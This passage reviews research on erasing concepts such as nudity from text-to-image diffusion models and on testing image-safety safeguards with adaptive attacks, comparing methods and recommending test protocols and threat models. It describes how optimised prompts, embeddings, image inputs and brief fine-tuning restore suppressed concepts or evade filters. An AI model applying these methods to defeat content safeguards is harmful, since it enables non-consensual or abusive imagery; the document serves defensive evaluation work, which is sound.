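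UCE uses a closed-form formula to compute new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers, without training. The edit replaces the target concept and is meant to preserve a list of others. RECE repeats this kind of edit to remove embeddings that could still regenerate the concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

### Avoidance and destruction

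Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways suppression might work. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but retains the information needed to generate it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any method. They expect destruction to resist more attacks but also to damage neighbouring concepts.

The pictures a model draws in place of a suppressed concept are a clue to whether the concept is gone. Under gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at reproducing the concept, the model tended to draw one consistent substitute. Destroying the concept should have this effect, because the prompt still guides the model but the nearest thing it can draw is something else. ESD gave more varied pictures, closer to what a model draws without a prompt. The clue is not decisive, since Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce a consistent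 substitute.

### Seven methods under several probes

Lu and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after applying seven erasure methods: UCE, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent, Task Vector and two versions of ESD. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The targets were ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three art styles.

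The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the removed object. It covers only the ten objects and omits the version of ESD that edits only cross-attention, whose results were mostly close to UCE's.

| Probe | Access needed | UCE | RECE | ESD (U-Net) | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Text box | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
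| Optimised prompt | Weights to find it, text box to use it | 26.8 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Completion from step 5 | Control of the starting image | 42.7 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Completion from step 10 | Control of the starting image | 62.1 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | Control of the denoising process | 21.9 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Optimised embedding | Weights | 71.2 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
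| *Unrelated concepts recognised (higher is better)* | – | 75.0 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

An optimised prompt is text found by an automated search for wording that brings the concept back. An optimised embedding is a vector that need not correspond to any text. In the completion tests, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the suppressed model carries out the remaining steps. The noise probe adds randomness at each step and keeps the best match from 24 images, so the extra attempts probably explain some of its success.

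### How the verdict changes with access

Every method works against someone who types ordinary prompts, and UCE is arguably the best choice in that case. The original model drew recognisable target objects 78% of the time. UCE drew unrelated concepts recognisably 75.0% of the time, which suggests a loss of about three percentage points. STEREO's score of 52.8% suggests a loss of about 25 points, almost a third of the original ability.

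Optimised prompts make UCE look much weaker. Finding them requires the suppressed model's weights, but anyone can then type them, so a closed service is also at risk if prompts found on a similar model transfer to it. Against these prompts, RECE looks like the best compromise. The attack success rate is 3.5 points lower for STEREO, but with only 30 prompts per concept, chance could just about explain that gap, and STEREO does far worse on unrelated concepts.

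RECE loses this advantage if the service accepts images. An image-to-image feature typically adds noise to an uploaded image and denoises it from partway through the process, much as in the completion tests. In those tests, the object reappeared in 36.5% of images with RECE and 3.2% with STEREO when denoising began at step 5. STEREO's rate rose to 21.2% from step 10, so its resistance to optimised text doesn't fully carry over to image inputs.

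Lu and colleagues also tested inpainting, in which the model fills in a hidden part of a picture. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, but these figures are of little use because it was given the whole image and the mask covered only about a fifth of it. CLIP scores for the masked area alone are more useful. The undefended model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. Task Vector was therefore close to UCE on this probe, although it resisted optimised embeddings far better.

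UCE and RECE are poor choices against an adversary who has the weights and can supply an embedding directly, with recovery rates of 71.2% and 58.2%. Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO keep the rate below 7%, but they do a lot of damage to other concepts. Testing with an embedding can also miss a concept that the model can still generate. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church from models suppressed with gradient ascent or STEREO when the optimised prompt and embedding had both failed.

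How the methods rank therefore depends on the threat model. For the same model, a publisher of open weights would prefer STEREO, while a hosted text-only service could reasonably reject it. A label such as "robust to attacks" is of little use unless it names the probe used.

### When recovery does not prove that knowledge survived

Some probes give the model information about the concept being tested. Lu and colleagues optimised each embedding on 100 images, so a success could partly reflect what the embedding learned from them. The 0.6% result for gradient ascent shows that the images alone are not always enough for a success, but that model also drew unrelated concepts badly, so it may have lost some of its general ability to use an embedding.

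*TINA+* (2026) describes a probe that starts from a picture of the concept, works backwards to a noisy latent, and checks whether the suppressed model can regenerate the concept from there. It reports that one existing method of this kind produced recognisable pictures even from a randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing. Regeneration is therefore not enough to show that a model has retained a concept unless the path from noise to picture is one the model would normally follow.

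To check whether a probe is recovering the concept from the model or supplying it, a tester can run the same probe on a model that never learned the concept. If the probe succeeds there too, the information came from the probe's input. For a service that lets users upload pictures, though, that success is still a security failure, because the adversary gets the image either way.

### Light fine-tuning

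An adversary who can change the weights can also try to restore a suppressed concept with a little extra training. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this on ten objects suppressed with ESD or UCE. They tried reversing the direction of ESD's training, and they tried DreamBooth, a common way to personalise a model with a few example pictures.

| Suppression method | Original model | After suppression | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
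|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

In a timing test on one object, each kind of fine-tuning took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. ESD looked much stronger than UCE before fine-tuning, but reversed training almost completely restored the objects ESD had suppressed.

The results are weaker evidence that the original knowledge survived. DreamBooth trains on pictures of the concept, so it can teach the model the concept as well as recover it. When applied after UCE, it raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%, so the training pictures probably contributed. It also reduced recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15.0%, which shows that fine-tuning can also do damage. Reversed ESD needs no pictures, but the notation leaves some doubt about whether its training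 signal comes from the suppressed model or the original. If it comes from the original, the training partly copies the concept back.

These doubts hardly matter to someone who publishes weights, because an adversary can restore many of the objects in minutes either way. A hosted service can prevent this attack by keeping control of the weights. But if it lets customers personalise a model with their own pictures, they can do something close to the DreamBooth test, and the service should include that in its threat model.

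### What the 2026 methods change

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, change only the text encoder. They train it on 250 pairs of prompts, each with an explicit version and a harmless one, so that a second network struggles to tell their embeddings apart. Their argument rests on the bound

$$R_{\text{explicit}}\le R_{\text{harmless}}+\tfrac12\,d$$

where each $R$ is the chance that prompts of that kind produce the concept, and $d$ measures how well a classifier can separate the two groups of embeddings. If the groups become indistinguishable, explicit prompts are no more dangerous than harmless ones. The bound covers prompts like those in the explicit group, however, and an adversary will look for others. TEA also leaves the image network unchanged, so someone with the weights could put the original encoder back. In the terms used by Lu and colleagues, this is avoidance by design.

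AEGIS changes the U-Net. Its training target uses an embedding optimised to lie near the centre of a group of related meanings, rather than the embedding of a single word. It also trains on adversarial prompts and limits how far the weights move from their original values. ForceForget uses reinforcement learning, with one reward for harmless images and another for preserving the safe part of the scene. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies a similar approach to FLUX.1 Schnell, alternating between removing the concept and preserving unrelated content.

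| Method | Robustness tests for nudity | Result | Unrelated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | Published adversarial prompts and three white-box attacks | 1.1% average success for the published prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Accuracy on other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6% when ten were removed |
| AEGIS | Three prompt attacks, including white-box ones | 3.5% to 12.1% success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.303 |
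| ForceForget | Published adversarial prompts and image input | At most 0.4% unsafe with prompts, 3.6% with nude input images | 90.7% accuracy on celebrities |
| *FlowErase-RL* | Ordinary I2P prompts and four prompt attacks | 8.7% of detected nudity remained on average | Other objects kept 98.1% of their original accuracy when one was removed |

The results are not directly comparable. *FlowErase-RL* reports an attack success rate, but calculates it as the number of exposed body parts after suppression divided by the number before. On I2P, for example, the count fell from 602 to 53, which gives the reported 8.8%. For P4D attacks on AdvUnlearn, Farashah and colleagues report 1.1% success, while Fengpeng Li and colleagues report 80.1%. These two figures probably concern different defences, because Li's team applied AdvUnlearn to the U-Net, whereas Farashah's team describes it as a text-encoder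 method.

The TEA and AEGIS results are more convincing because they include white-box attacks, one of which succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 8.5% of the time against AEGIS. ForceForget's near-perfect results with prompts come from fixed published sets, so they are weak evidence of how it would fare against an adversary who studies ForceForget itself. Its image test is more informative. When Han and Li supplied 800 nude pictures and a prompt asking for nudity, ForceForget returned safe images 96.4% of the time, compared with only 8% to 29% for five earlier methods. ESD's rate was 12.4%, a failure that an operator testing only text would have missed.

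Robust training may also defend against the wrong attack route. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO focus their resistance on prompts or embeddings, while newer probes work directly from images. Fine-tuning is another gap, and Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to relearning as an open problem.

### Results on newer models

Suppressing a concept successfully in Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not reliably carry over to other versions. When AEGIS was used to suppress nudity, three attacks succeeded between 3.5% and 12.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and between 12.7% and 35.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Fengpeng Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make its concepts harder to isolate.

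Diffusion transformers are even harder for methods designed around cross-attention. Fan and colleagues call the resulting partial removal "concept residue". On FLUX.1 Schnell, *FlowErase-RL* reports that an adapted version of ESD left an average of 50.8% of the detected nudity, nearly six times as much as its own method. Replacing the text encoder is easier but less thorough. The encoder from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* cut nudity on FLUX.1-dev by nearly half without changing the CLIP score on everyday captions.

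TEA did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it reduced average attack success from 42.8% to 7.5%. When Farashah and colleagues moved the trained encoders to FLUX.1-dev without further training, the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining successes may be judging errors. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet counted 48.1% of the images as successes, including some of clothed people, while Llava Guard counted 16.5%. Llava Guard also gave lower rates than NudeNet did for the undefended model, so a fair comparison needs the same judge before and after suppression.

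### Whether the cost to other concepts has fallen

The trade-off between robustness and preserving other content seems to have narrowed for prompt-based attacks on a single erased concept. In tests by Fengpeng Li and colleagues, AEGIS resisted all three nudity attacks better than STEREO and also kept a higher CLIP score, 0.303 against 0.286. TEA had the best image-quality scores of the five methods that kept average attack success below 5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still finds that STEREO and DUO, another method built for robustness, are generally harder to attack but significantly worse at preserving other content.

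The usual quality measures may miss some of the damage. Many papers use CLIP scores and FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of a reference set. Both typically use everyday captions, few of which involve the concepts closest to the one removed. When Fengpeng Li and colleagues used STEREO to remove churches, the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.284, or about 9%. The recognition test by Lu and colleagues, averaged over many removed concepts, suggests a loss of almost a third. These measures use different scales, but an operator can see much more clearly from the recognition test what users would lose.

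Tests on named people, objects and styles are therefore better evidence. Tests for nudity should also include harmless pictures of people, since a model can avoid nudity by drawing people badly or not at all. Han and Li found that models failed to produce recognisable celebrities after two earlier methods, MACE and Co-Erasing, had suppressed nudity. ForceForget did much better, with 90.7% accuracy, but it also changed everyday images, raising FID from 19.59 to 26.73 (lower is better).

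Removing more concepts also does more damage to the concepts meant to be preserved. TEA's accuracy on celebrities it was meant to preserve was 89.7% after removing one person and 82.6% after removing ten. With *FlowErase-RL*, accuracy on other objects fell from 97.5% with one object removed to 91.5% with three and 71.3% with five. A content policy such as SafeGuider's has seven broad categories, each containing many concepts, so an operator needs to measure the damage with the whole policy in force.

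## Testing with an adversary who knows the defence

In SafeGuider's threat model, the adversary has full knowledge of the defences. None of the six prompt sets behind its main results can test SafeGuider against such an adversary, because other teams made those prompts to get past other systems. A low success rate on them shows only that old attacks rarely work against the new defence.

The success of a fixed attack depends heavily on the system it targets. *CIPHER* (2026) ran eleven published attacks under one protocol. They succeeded 65% to 75% of the time on average against three open models, but each succeeded less than 4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-image-2, and three never succeeded. Fixed attacks can't show whether GPT-image-2 is much safer or its safeguards just differ from the ones these attacks were built to beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues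 found that adaptive attacks beat two language-model defences more than 95% of the time, though fixed attacks had beaten them as little as 1% of the time.

### SafeGuider's adaptive test

Qi and colleagues did run an adaptive test, starting from the P4D prompts. They scored it by multiplying two shares:

$$\text{adaptive success rate} = \text{share of prompts that pass the recogniser} \times \text{share of those that give an unsafe image}$$

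NudeNet judged the images. Without adaptation, the rate with SafeGuider in place was 0.46%.

The team first tried adding extra special tokens to the prompts, an idea borrowed from attacks on language models. The rate stayed at 0.46%. Qi and colleagues explain that CLIP still gathers the prompt's meaning in the final end-of-sequence token, the one SafeGuider reads.

They then re-optimised the prompts automatically, using a weight that balanced evading SafeGuider against producing harmful output. With no weight on evasion, the rate was again 0.46%. With all the weight on evasion, 7.34% of the prompts passed the recogniser, but only 13.33% of those gave an unsafe image, for an overall rate of 0.98%. The rate was highest, at 1.84%, when the two aims had equal weight.

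In a third test, Qi and colleagues replaced the end-of-sequence row of a finished embedding with the row from a harmless prompt. This got past the recogniser, but they do not count it as an attack because nobody can turn the altered embedding back into a prompt. That is reasonable for a service that accepts only text, but a service that let customers submit embeddings directly would have to count it as a successful bypass.

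### Whether evasion removes the harm

Qi and colleagues conclude that a prompt that evades the recogniser has usually lost what made it harmful, because the recogniser detects the harmful meaning that a prompt's embedding needs to produce a forbidden image. The share of passing prompts that gave unsafe images fell from 100% to 13.33%, which fits this explanation.

However, the search made the dilemma more likely. It measured harmful output by the harmful meaning in the prompt's embedding, which the recogniser also checks, so its two aims were bound to conflict. A search that scored the finished images could also reward prompts that have harmless-looking embeddings but still produce forbidden pictures. Huang and colleagues showed that such prompts exist. When they tried visual synonyms for nudity on the full SafeGuider system, 37% gave images flagged as unsafe, although nobody had designed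 them to beat SafeGuider.

The choice of starting prompts also favoured the defence. The recogniser missed a share of I2P's sexual prompts about twelve times as high as its share for P4D. Both P4D and the method used to re-optimise it belong to the symbol-injection family, so the test left out adaptive vocabulary substitution, which the threat model also names. P4D covers only sexual content, so the result gives little evidence about the other six categories that SafeGuider is meant to block.

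### How much 1.84% can support

Like the 0.46%, the adaptive rates suggest a set of 218 prompts, because 1.84% and 7.34% would equal 4 and 16 prompts out of 218. This inference doesn't fit every figure, since 13.33% can't be a share of 16 prompts and the undefended rate of 87.22% doesn't match a whole number out of 218.

If the inference is right, the headline result is based on about four successes. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 4.6%, so the test would not support a claim that fewer than 2% of such prompts succeed. It also cannot show that adapting the attack helped, since chance could explain a rise from one success to four.

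The maximum also comes from a single setting, whereas a real adversary could try several settings for each prompt. The three settings above gave about one, four and two successes. If each success came from a different prompt, seven of the 218 prompts (3.2%) would have succeeded at least once.

A larger omission is that the adaptive success rate, like the rates in SafeGuider's main results, doesn't count images made from flagged and rewritten prompts. When the attack put all its weight on evasion, the recogniser still flagged about 202 of the 218 prompts. If one in twenty of those produced an unsafe image after rewriting, the ten extra successes would raise the rate from about 1% to 5.5%. One in twenty is plausible, given the nudity that remained after rewriting in the team's tests. An adversary with full knowledge would also attack the rewriting step, which none of the reported strategies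 did.

Even a much larger test would measure only how well the safeguard resists this search, not a better one. Nasr and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks, which Qi and colleagues used, are still unreliable for text because prompts are made of discrete tokens and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. They were writing about language models, but a search for image prompts faces the same difficulty. A search may fail because successful prompts are rare or because the method is bad at finding them.

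### The white-box test of AEGIS

Huang and colleagues tested their own defence against a white-box adversary. It is called AEGIS, like the unrelated concept-suppression method, and it works inside the image model. At each denoising step, it compares the output of selected attention heads with their output for a plain description of the forbidden concept, and pushes similar outputs away:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\hat a, \qquad \omega=\min\Big(1,\max\Big(0,\frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\Big)\Big)$$

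Here $v$ is a head's output, $a$ is its output for the forbidden concept, and $\hat a$ is $a$ scaled to length 1. For nudity, $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.01, so a cosine similarity of just 0.01 triggers the full push, which is six times as long as the head's original output.

The simulated adversary could adjust part of the prompt's embedding to reduce the activity that AEGIS monitors, while keeping the embedding close to the original. A weight again set the balance between the two aims. Giving more weight to evasion reduced the monitored activity but moved the embedding further from the original prompt. The share of unsafe images stayed "near zero" at every setting. Huang and colleagues conclude that avoiding the monitored heads does not bring back the forbidden content.

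This test is better than SafeGuider's in two ways. It scores the images that the complete defence returns, so no output goes uncounted, and the adversary can alter embeddings directly, which gives it more freedom than typing words would. But it has a similar weakness, because the search was rewarded for avoiding certain activity and staying near a prompt, not for producing an unsafe image. The formula suggests another reason the search failed. Cutting a head's similarity from 0.5 to 0.05 would count as good progress on evasion but would leave the push exactly as strong.

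"Near zero" is also imprecise. If the team used all 89 of its visual synonyms for nudity and none succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%. Running the optimised prompts without the defence would also help, by showing whether they still produced unsafe images for AEGIS to stop.

Fixed prompts produced unsafe images more often than the adaptive attack did. With AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 9% of the images from Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts were unsafe. On FLUX.1-dev, 48% were unsafe with Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 40% with visual synonyms. The adaptive attack's near-zero result is therefore not the worst case even on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an operator using FLUX should disregard it.

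### When the test gives the adversary the wrong powers

Jing and colleagues' defence, PromptSafe, adds a learned vector to the prompt's embedding. A gate network estimates how harmful the prompt is and sets the vector's strength. The team ran two adaptive tests, whose results appear below with those for the other two defences.

| Defence | What the adversary could alter | Result before adaptation | Adaptive result |
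|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | The prompt | 0.46% | At most 1.84%, counting only prompts that passed the recogniser |
| AEGIS | Part of the prompt's embedding | 0–9% on fixed prompt sets | "Near zero" |
| PromptSafe, first test | The training of the defensive vector | 6.25% | 9.13% |
| PromptSafe, second test | The embedding that the gate reads | 6.25% | 11.00% |

In the first PromptSafe test, the adversary can interfere with the defence's training. This is a serious threat if someone tampers with the developer's systems, but it is outside a threat model in which the adversary only submits prompts. The second test changes the embedding directly, and there may be no text that produces the same change. Neither result shows what a user could achieve with prompts alone. The results aren't upper limits either, because both tests restricted the size of the changes and the first used only 20 optimisation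 steps.

The second test is still useful for finding the weak component. The attack cut the gate's accuracy on harmful prompts from 99.13% to 69.63% and lowered image quality on harmless prompts. But the share of unsafe images rose by less than five percentage points, probably because the gate adjusts the defence by degree. Its average harm score for harmful prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.59, which leaves more than half of the protection in place. A filter that either passed or blocked each prompt might have failed more sharply.

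### Stress tests run by agents

Each defence above faced at most three strategies, all chosen by its own developers. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of strategy. Their system, STACE, is designed to base its tests on published research, divide the work among specialised agents, and use the results of each round to plan the next.

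In STACE, one agent draws on summaries of earlier papers to propose a way to test a model for a suppressed concept. A second agent critiques the proposal's novelty, feasibility and detail. A third writes and runs the code, and a detector or a vision-language model checks the images for the concept. STACE then summarises the results for the next round. In the main experiment, STACE ran ten rounds of ten images for each of ten concepts, all suppressed with ESD in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five other methods were also allotted 100 images per concept.

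The table shows the share of images in which the suppressed concept reappeared, for four of the concepts and on average. The last row shows the result of the most successful method for each concept.

| Test method | Nudity | Violence | Van Gogh | Superman | Average of all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by GPT-5 | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Coreference Prompt | 38% | 28% | 32% | 1% | 37.5% |
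| Probes by Lu and colleagues | 10% | 27% | 57% | 12% | 40.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 84% | 54% | 56% | 2% | 48.9% |
| JailFuzzer | 52% | 69% | 40% | 3% | 42.3% |
| STACE | 67% | 20% | 90% | 17% | 51.1% |
| Best method for each concept | 84% | 69% | 90% | 17% | 62.2% |

STACE has the highest average, but its lead is smaller than the paper reports. Xue, Chen and colleagues give Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9%, but the ten results they list for it average 48.9%, which cuts STACE's lead from 5.2 points to 2.2. STACE did best on art styles and fictional characters, where most other methods found few failures. On nudity and violence, which matter most for a content policy, other methods found more failures than STACE. A tester who used only STACE would have put the failure rate for violence at 20%, but JailFuzzer reached 69% on the same model with the same number of images.

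No method was best on every concept, so a test should combine several. Choosing the best one for each concept raises the average to 62.2%, 11 points more than STACE alone. Much of the benefit of adaptive testing may come from trying different kinds of search rather than improving one. The critic agent, for example, made little measurable difference. Without it, 63% of proposed tests exposed at least one failure, compared with 62% to 68% with it, depending on the number of rounds of criticism.

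STACE's results on stronger suppression show how broken tests can make a defence look more effective than it is. When ESD was trained for 500 epochs instead of 200, the share of successful tests fell from 68% to 39%. But the share of tests whose code ran also fell, from 92% to 71%, and a test that never runs can't expose a failure. Among the tests that ran, the success rate fell from roughly 74% to 55%. The longer training probably helped, but about a third of the apparent improvement came from tests that didn't run.

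### Running a credible adaptive test

The test should begin with the complete system that users will face and the threat model that the operator claims to meet. If that threat model assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the safeguards, testers need the design, code, weights and thresholds of every safeguard, because an operator can't assume that these will stay secret. Testers should be able to send the system only what a user could send. Experiments on embeddings or single components are useful for finding weak points, but testers should report those results separately.

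At least some of the testers should have no stake in the defence. Developers know where it is likely to be weak, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand, but they also have an incentive to stop looking if they find nothing. Two outside teams, Jing and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, evaluated SafeGuider, but both were promoting competing defences and neither adapted its attack to SafeGuider. An adaptive test by a neutral team would be more informative. All testers need authorisation, a closed system and a rule for storing or destroying what they produce. The test should exclude content that is illegal to generate, unless the law makes an exception for testing.

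Both human testers and automated attacks should be used to test the system. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases on a selection of language-model defences, while human testers together succeeded in all of them. The human testing was a competition with more than 500 participants, so the difference partly reflects the effort they put in. A small developer can't match that effort, but it can release the code and a simple interface so that others can try to break the defence.

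The automated part needs several kinds of search method: one that uses the model's internals, one that rewrites requests in ordinary language, and one that learns from the service's responses. All of them should start from the same forbidden requests, taken from every category that the testers may lawfully generate, and at least one method should target each safeguard. A request counts as broken if any method succeeds. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for agents that read web pages, applies this rule by taking the worst result over several attacks on each page. It then scores the attacks with fresh random noise. An image test should likewise generate new images from each successful prompt with new random seeds, so that the final rate does not depend on a single lucky image.

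The testers should set limits in advance on the number of submissions, computing time and hours of human work, and report how the success rate grew as they used these up. A short test can miss a sudden failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then failed almost completely. If the success rate is still rising when testing ends, the final figure is only a lower limit on what a more patient adversary could achieve. Automated testing needn't be expensive, since each successful STACE test cost about $0.19.

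Tests should score the images that reach the user, including those made from rewritten prompts, and the search for attacks should optimise for the same outcome. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts a success only when a prompt passes a text filter and at least one of its images is judged unsafe. For a fair comparison, the team had to change an older method that had rewarded harmful images alone and so produced openly harmful prompts. Stricter success criteria lower the measured success rate. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), an attack that adapts to each defence succeeded 55.79% of the time against Safe Latent Diffusion, or 47.37% if the image also had to match the request.

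The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded should not be the one that guided the search for attacks. A search that tries thousands of prompts will find some that exploit the judge's mistakes, and Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic safety judges can be exploited this way. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers of image models should do the same, and should also check a sample of the images marked safe.

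Once the developer has fixed the weaknesses, the testers need to search again. The old successful prompts have become another fixed set, so rerunning them only checks whether the developer has blocked those prompts.

### Spotting a weak test

An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one on the same defence is the easiest warning sign to check. An adversary with full knowledge could always reuse the fixed attack's prompts, so the adaptive attack should do at least as well as the best fixed one when both are scored the same way. AEGIS fails this check. SafeGuider may fail it too, but the 37% for visual synonyms and the 1.84% for adapted P4D prompts measure different things.

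If an attack never succeeds, the testers should run the same search against the undefended model and against an older defence with known weaknesses before trusting the result. If it fails there too, the fault is probably in the search. The testers should count crashed runs and unfinished searches separately from attacks that the defence stopped.

Readers should also be wary when a paper explains why an attack must fail but tests only one version of it. Qi and colleagues' dilemma is a reasonable hypothesis about searches that look for harm in the embedding. Testing it properly would mean searching for ordinary-language prompts that the recogniser scores as safe and judging them only by the pictures they produce.

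## Two completed threat models: a hosted service and released weights

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. The table below does this for two imaginary deployments. In the first, a general-purpose image service for adults receives a million requests a day through a website and a developer interface. In the second, a publisher offers a diffusion transformer for download, and artists and researchers run it on their own computers. All the figures are illustrative, and other developers could reasonably choose different ones.

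| Line | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images | SafeGuider's seven categories, written as conditions; every realistic sexual image of an identifiable person; child sexual abuse material | Realistic sexual images of anyone; child sexual abuse material |
| Judge | A classifier that no filter uses; people check every apparent success and 500 random images marked safe | The same |
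| Access to the weights | None in the first run; the filters' weights and thresholds in the second | Everything |
| Knowledge of the defences | The design of every safeguard | The suppression method and its training code |
| Feedback | Whatever the service shows a user | Images, gradients and internal activity |
| Attempts | 100 per forbidden request, over five accounts | On one graphics card, 10 minutes of computing per request, or 24 hours of fine-tuning |
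| Input channels | Text, uploaded pictures, edits over several turns | Text, pictures, embeddings, new training data |
| What the adversary cannot do | Read the image model's weights, alter a safeguard or break into the servers | Obtain the weights from before suppression |
| Place of the governor | Filters on text, uploads and finished images; account monitoring | Inside the weights |
| Maximum end-to-end success rate | 5 of 600 requests per attack family (95% interval 0.4% to 1.9%); for sexual images of identifiable people, none of 1,500 (below 0.2%) | 19 of 600 requests per attack method, including fine-tuning (2.0% to 4.9%) |
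| Maximum false positive rate | 36 of 10,000 ordinary prompts (below 0.5%); 36 of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky (below 5%) | Not applicable, because nothing refuses |
| Maximum quality loss | None on unflagged requests: the same seed must give the same picture | 36 of 1,000 harmless prompts close to the forbidden concept spoiled (below 5%) |
| Maximum added delay | 1 second if unflagged, 10 seconds if flagged | None |
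| Response to an unsafe prompt | Refusal for sexual images of identifiable people and for child abuse; otherwise safe completion, with a check on the new image | Whatever the altered model draws |
| Test sets | New requests in plain, indirect and injected versions; synthetic portraits to upload; harmless prompts from the service's own traffic | The sexual requests from the same set; pictures of the concept; harmless pictures of people |
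| Adaptive test | Several kinds of search and outside testers, all working through the public interface | Searches for prompts, embeddings and starting images; three kinds of fine-tuning |
| Events that require a new test | New model, text encoder, attack family, input channel or output format | The same, plus any new fine-tuning method |

### Where the hosted service's numbers come from

This service closes an account after 20 flagged requests, so an adversary with five accounts gets 100 attempts if a safeguard flags every failure. If 1% of the million daily requests come from people who each use all 100 attempts, there are about 100 such people a day. At a success rate of 2%, two of them get a forbidden image. Staff could investigate two cases a day. The limit applies to the first run, in which the adversary lacks the filters' weights. The operator reports the second run, in which the adversary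 has them, as the likely effect of a leak.

The limit for sexual images of identifiable people is ten times stricter, because each success harms a real person and could put the operator in breach of the EU ban. An operator who finds even 0.2% too high needs a much larger test, since showing a rate below 0.02% takes about 15,000 requests without a success.

Testers should not upload photographs of unsuspecting people. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, gives non-consensual intimate imagery as an example of misuse that may be too unethical to simulate realistically. The test therefore uses synthetic portraits of adults, which the filters must treat as real people. The operator claims no success rate for child sexual abuse material, although it can still add a specialised filter. OpenAI (2026) has published a model card for a classifier of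 such images, with a section on building it into a child safety system. The classifier's error rates would describe only that layer, not the whole service.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who makes 20 images a week is wrongly refused about once every ten weeks. The sample is 10,000 prompts so that a good service will usually pass. A service with a true rate of 0.3% meets the target, but it would pass a limit of three false positives in 2,000 prompts only about 15% of the time, compared with about 88% for a limit of 36 in 10,000. The attack limit has the same problem, since a service with a true attack success rate of 1% would pass a limit of five successes in 600 less than half the time. Doubling the sample to 1,200, with a limit of 14, raises its chance of passing to about 77%.

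The looser limit for prompts that sound risky is still hard to meet. Only the least safe of the five systems that Cheng and colleagues tested would have met it, though a service may do better on risky-sounding prompts from its own users.

The delay limit depends on how fast the service is without safeguards. OpenAI says the quicker of its two Images 2.6 models can produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, so one extra second is a noticeable share of the wait. Flagged requests get ten seconds because safe completion may require rewriting the prompt and generating a second image.

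### What changes when anyone can download the weights

The success rate for released weights has to be measured without an external filter, because users can delete the filter. The publisher also never sees the requests, so it can't limit attempts, close accounts or notice a new attack in the logs. NIST suggests that model hosting platforms use their terms of service and monitor for misuse. That could get a restored copy of the model taken off one website, but not off people's computers.

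The list of forbidden images also has to change. A hosted service can treat an uploaded photograph of a real person differently from an invented figure, but once weights are released, their publisher can't check who is in a picture or whether they agreed to it. The publisher in the table therefore tries to suppress all realistic sexual images. It leaves categories without a common appearance, such as illegal activities, off the list.

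The adversary must also be unable to get the weights from before suppression, which rules out this specification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The 5% limit is looser than the hosted service's because the adversary can do much more. The best results from Fengpeng Li and colleagues' suppression method suggest that the limit may be achievable for prompts and embeddings, but fine-tuning is harder to withstand. A hobbyist can easily run one graphics card for a day, and ESD and UCE, which Liu and Zhang undid in minutes, would almost certainly fail the fine-tuning test. A publisher whose method fails could keep the weights private, or release them and say clearly that the suppression only hinders people who don't fine-tune.

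Passing would be weaker evidence than it looks. All 600 requests go to one fine-tuned model, so the interval doesn't include the variation between training runs. Testers should repeat the training several times and report the worst result. The adversary can also continue after the test's time limit, and one person can share a working prompt or a restored model with everybody. For released weights, the success rate measures how much effort the first successful adversary needs.

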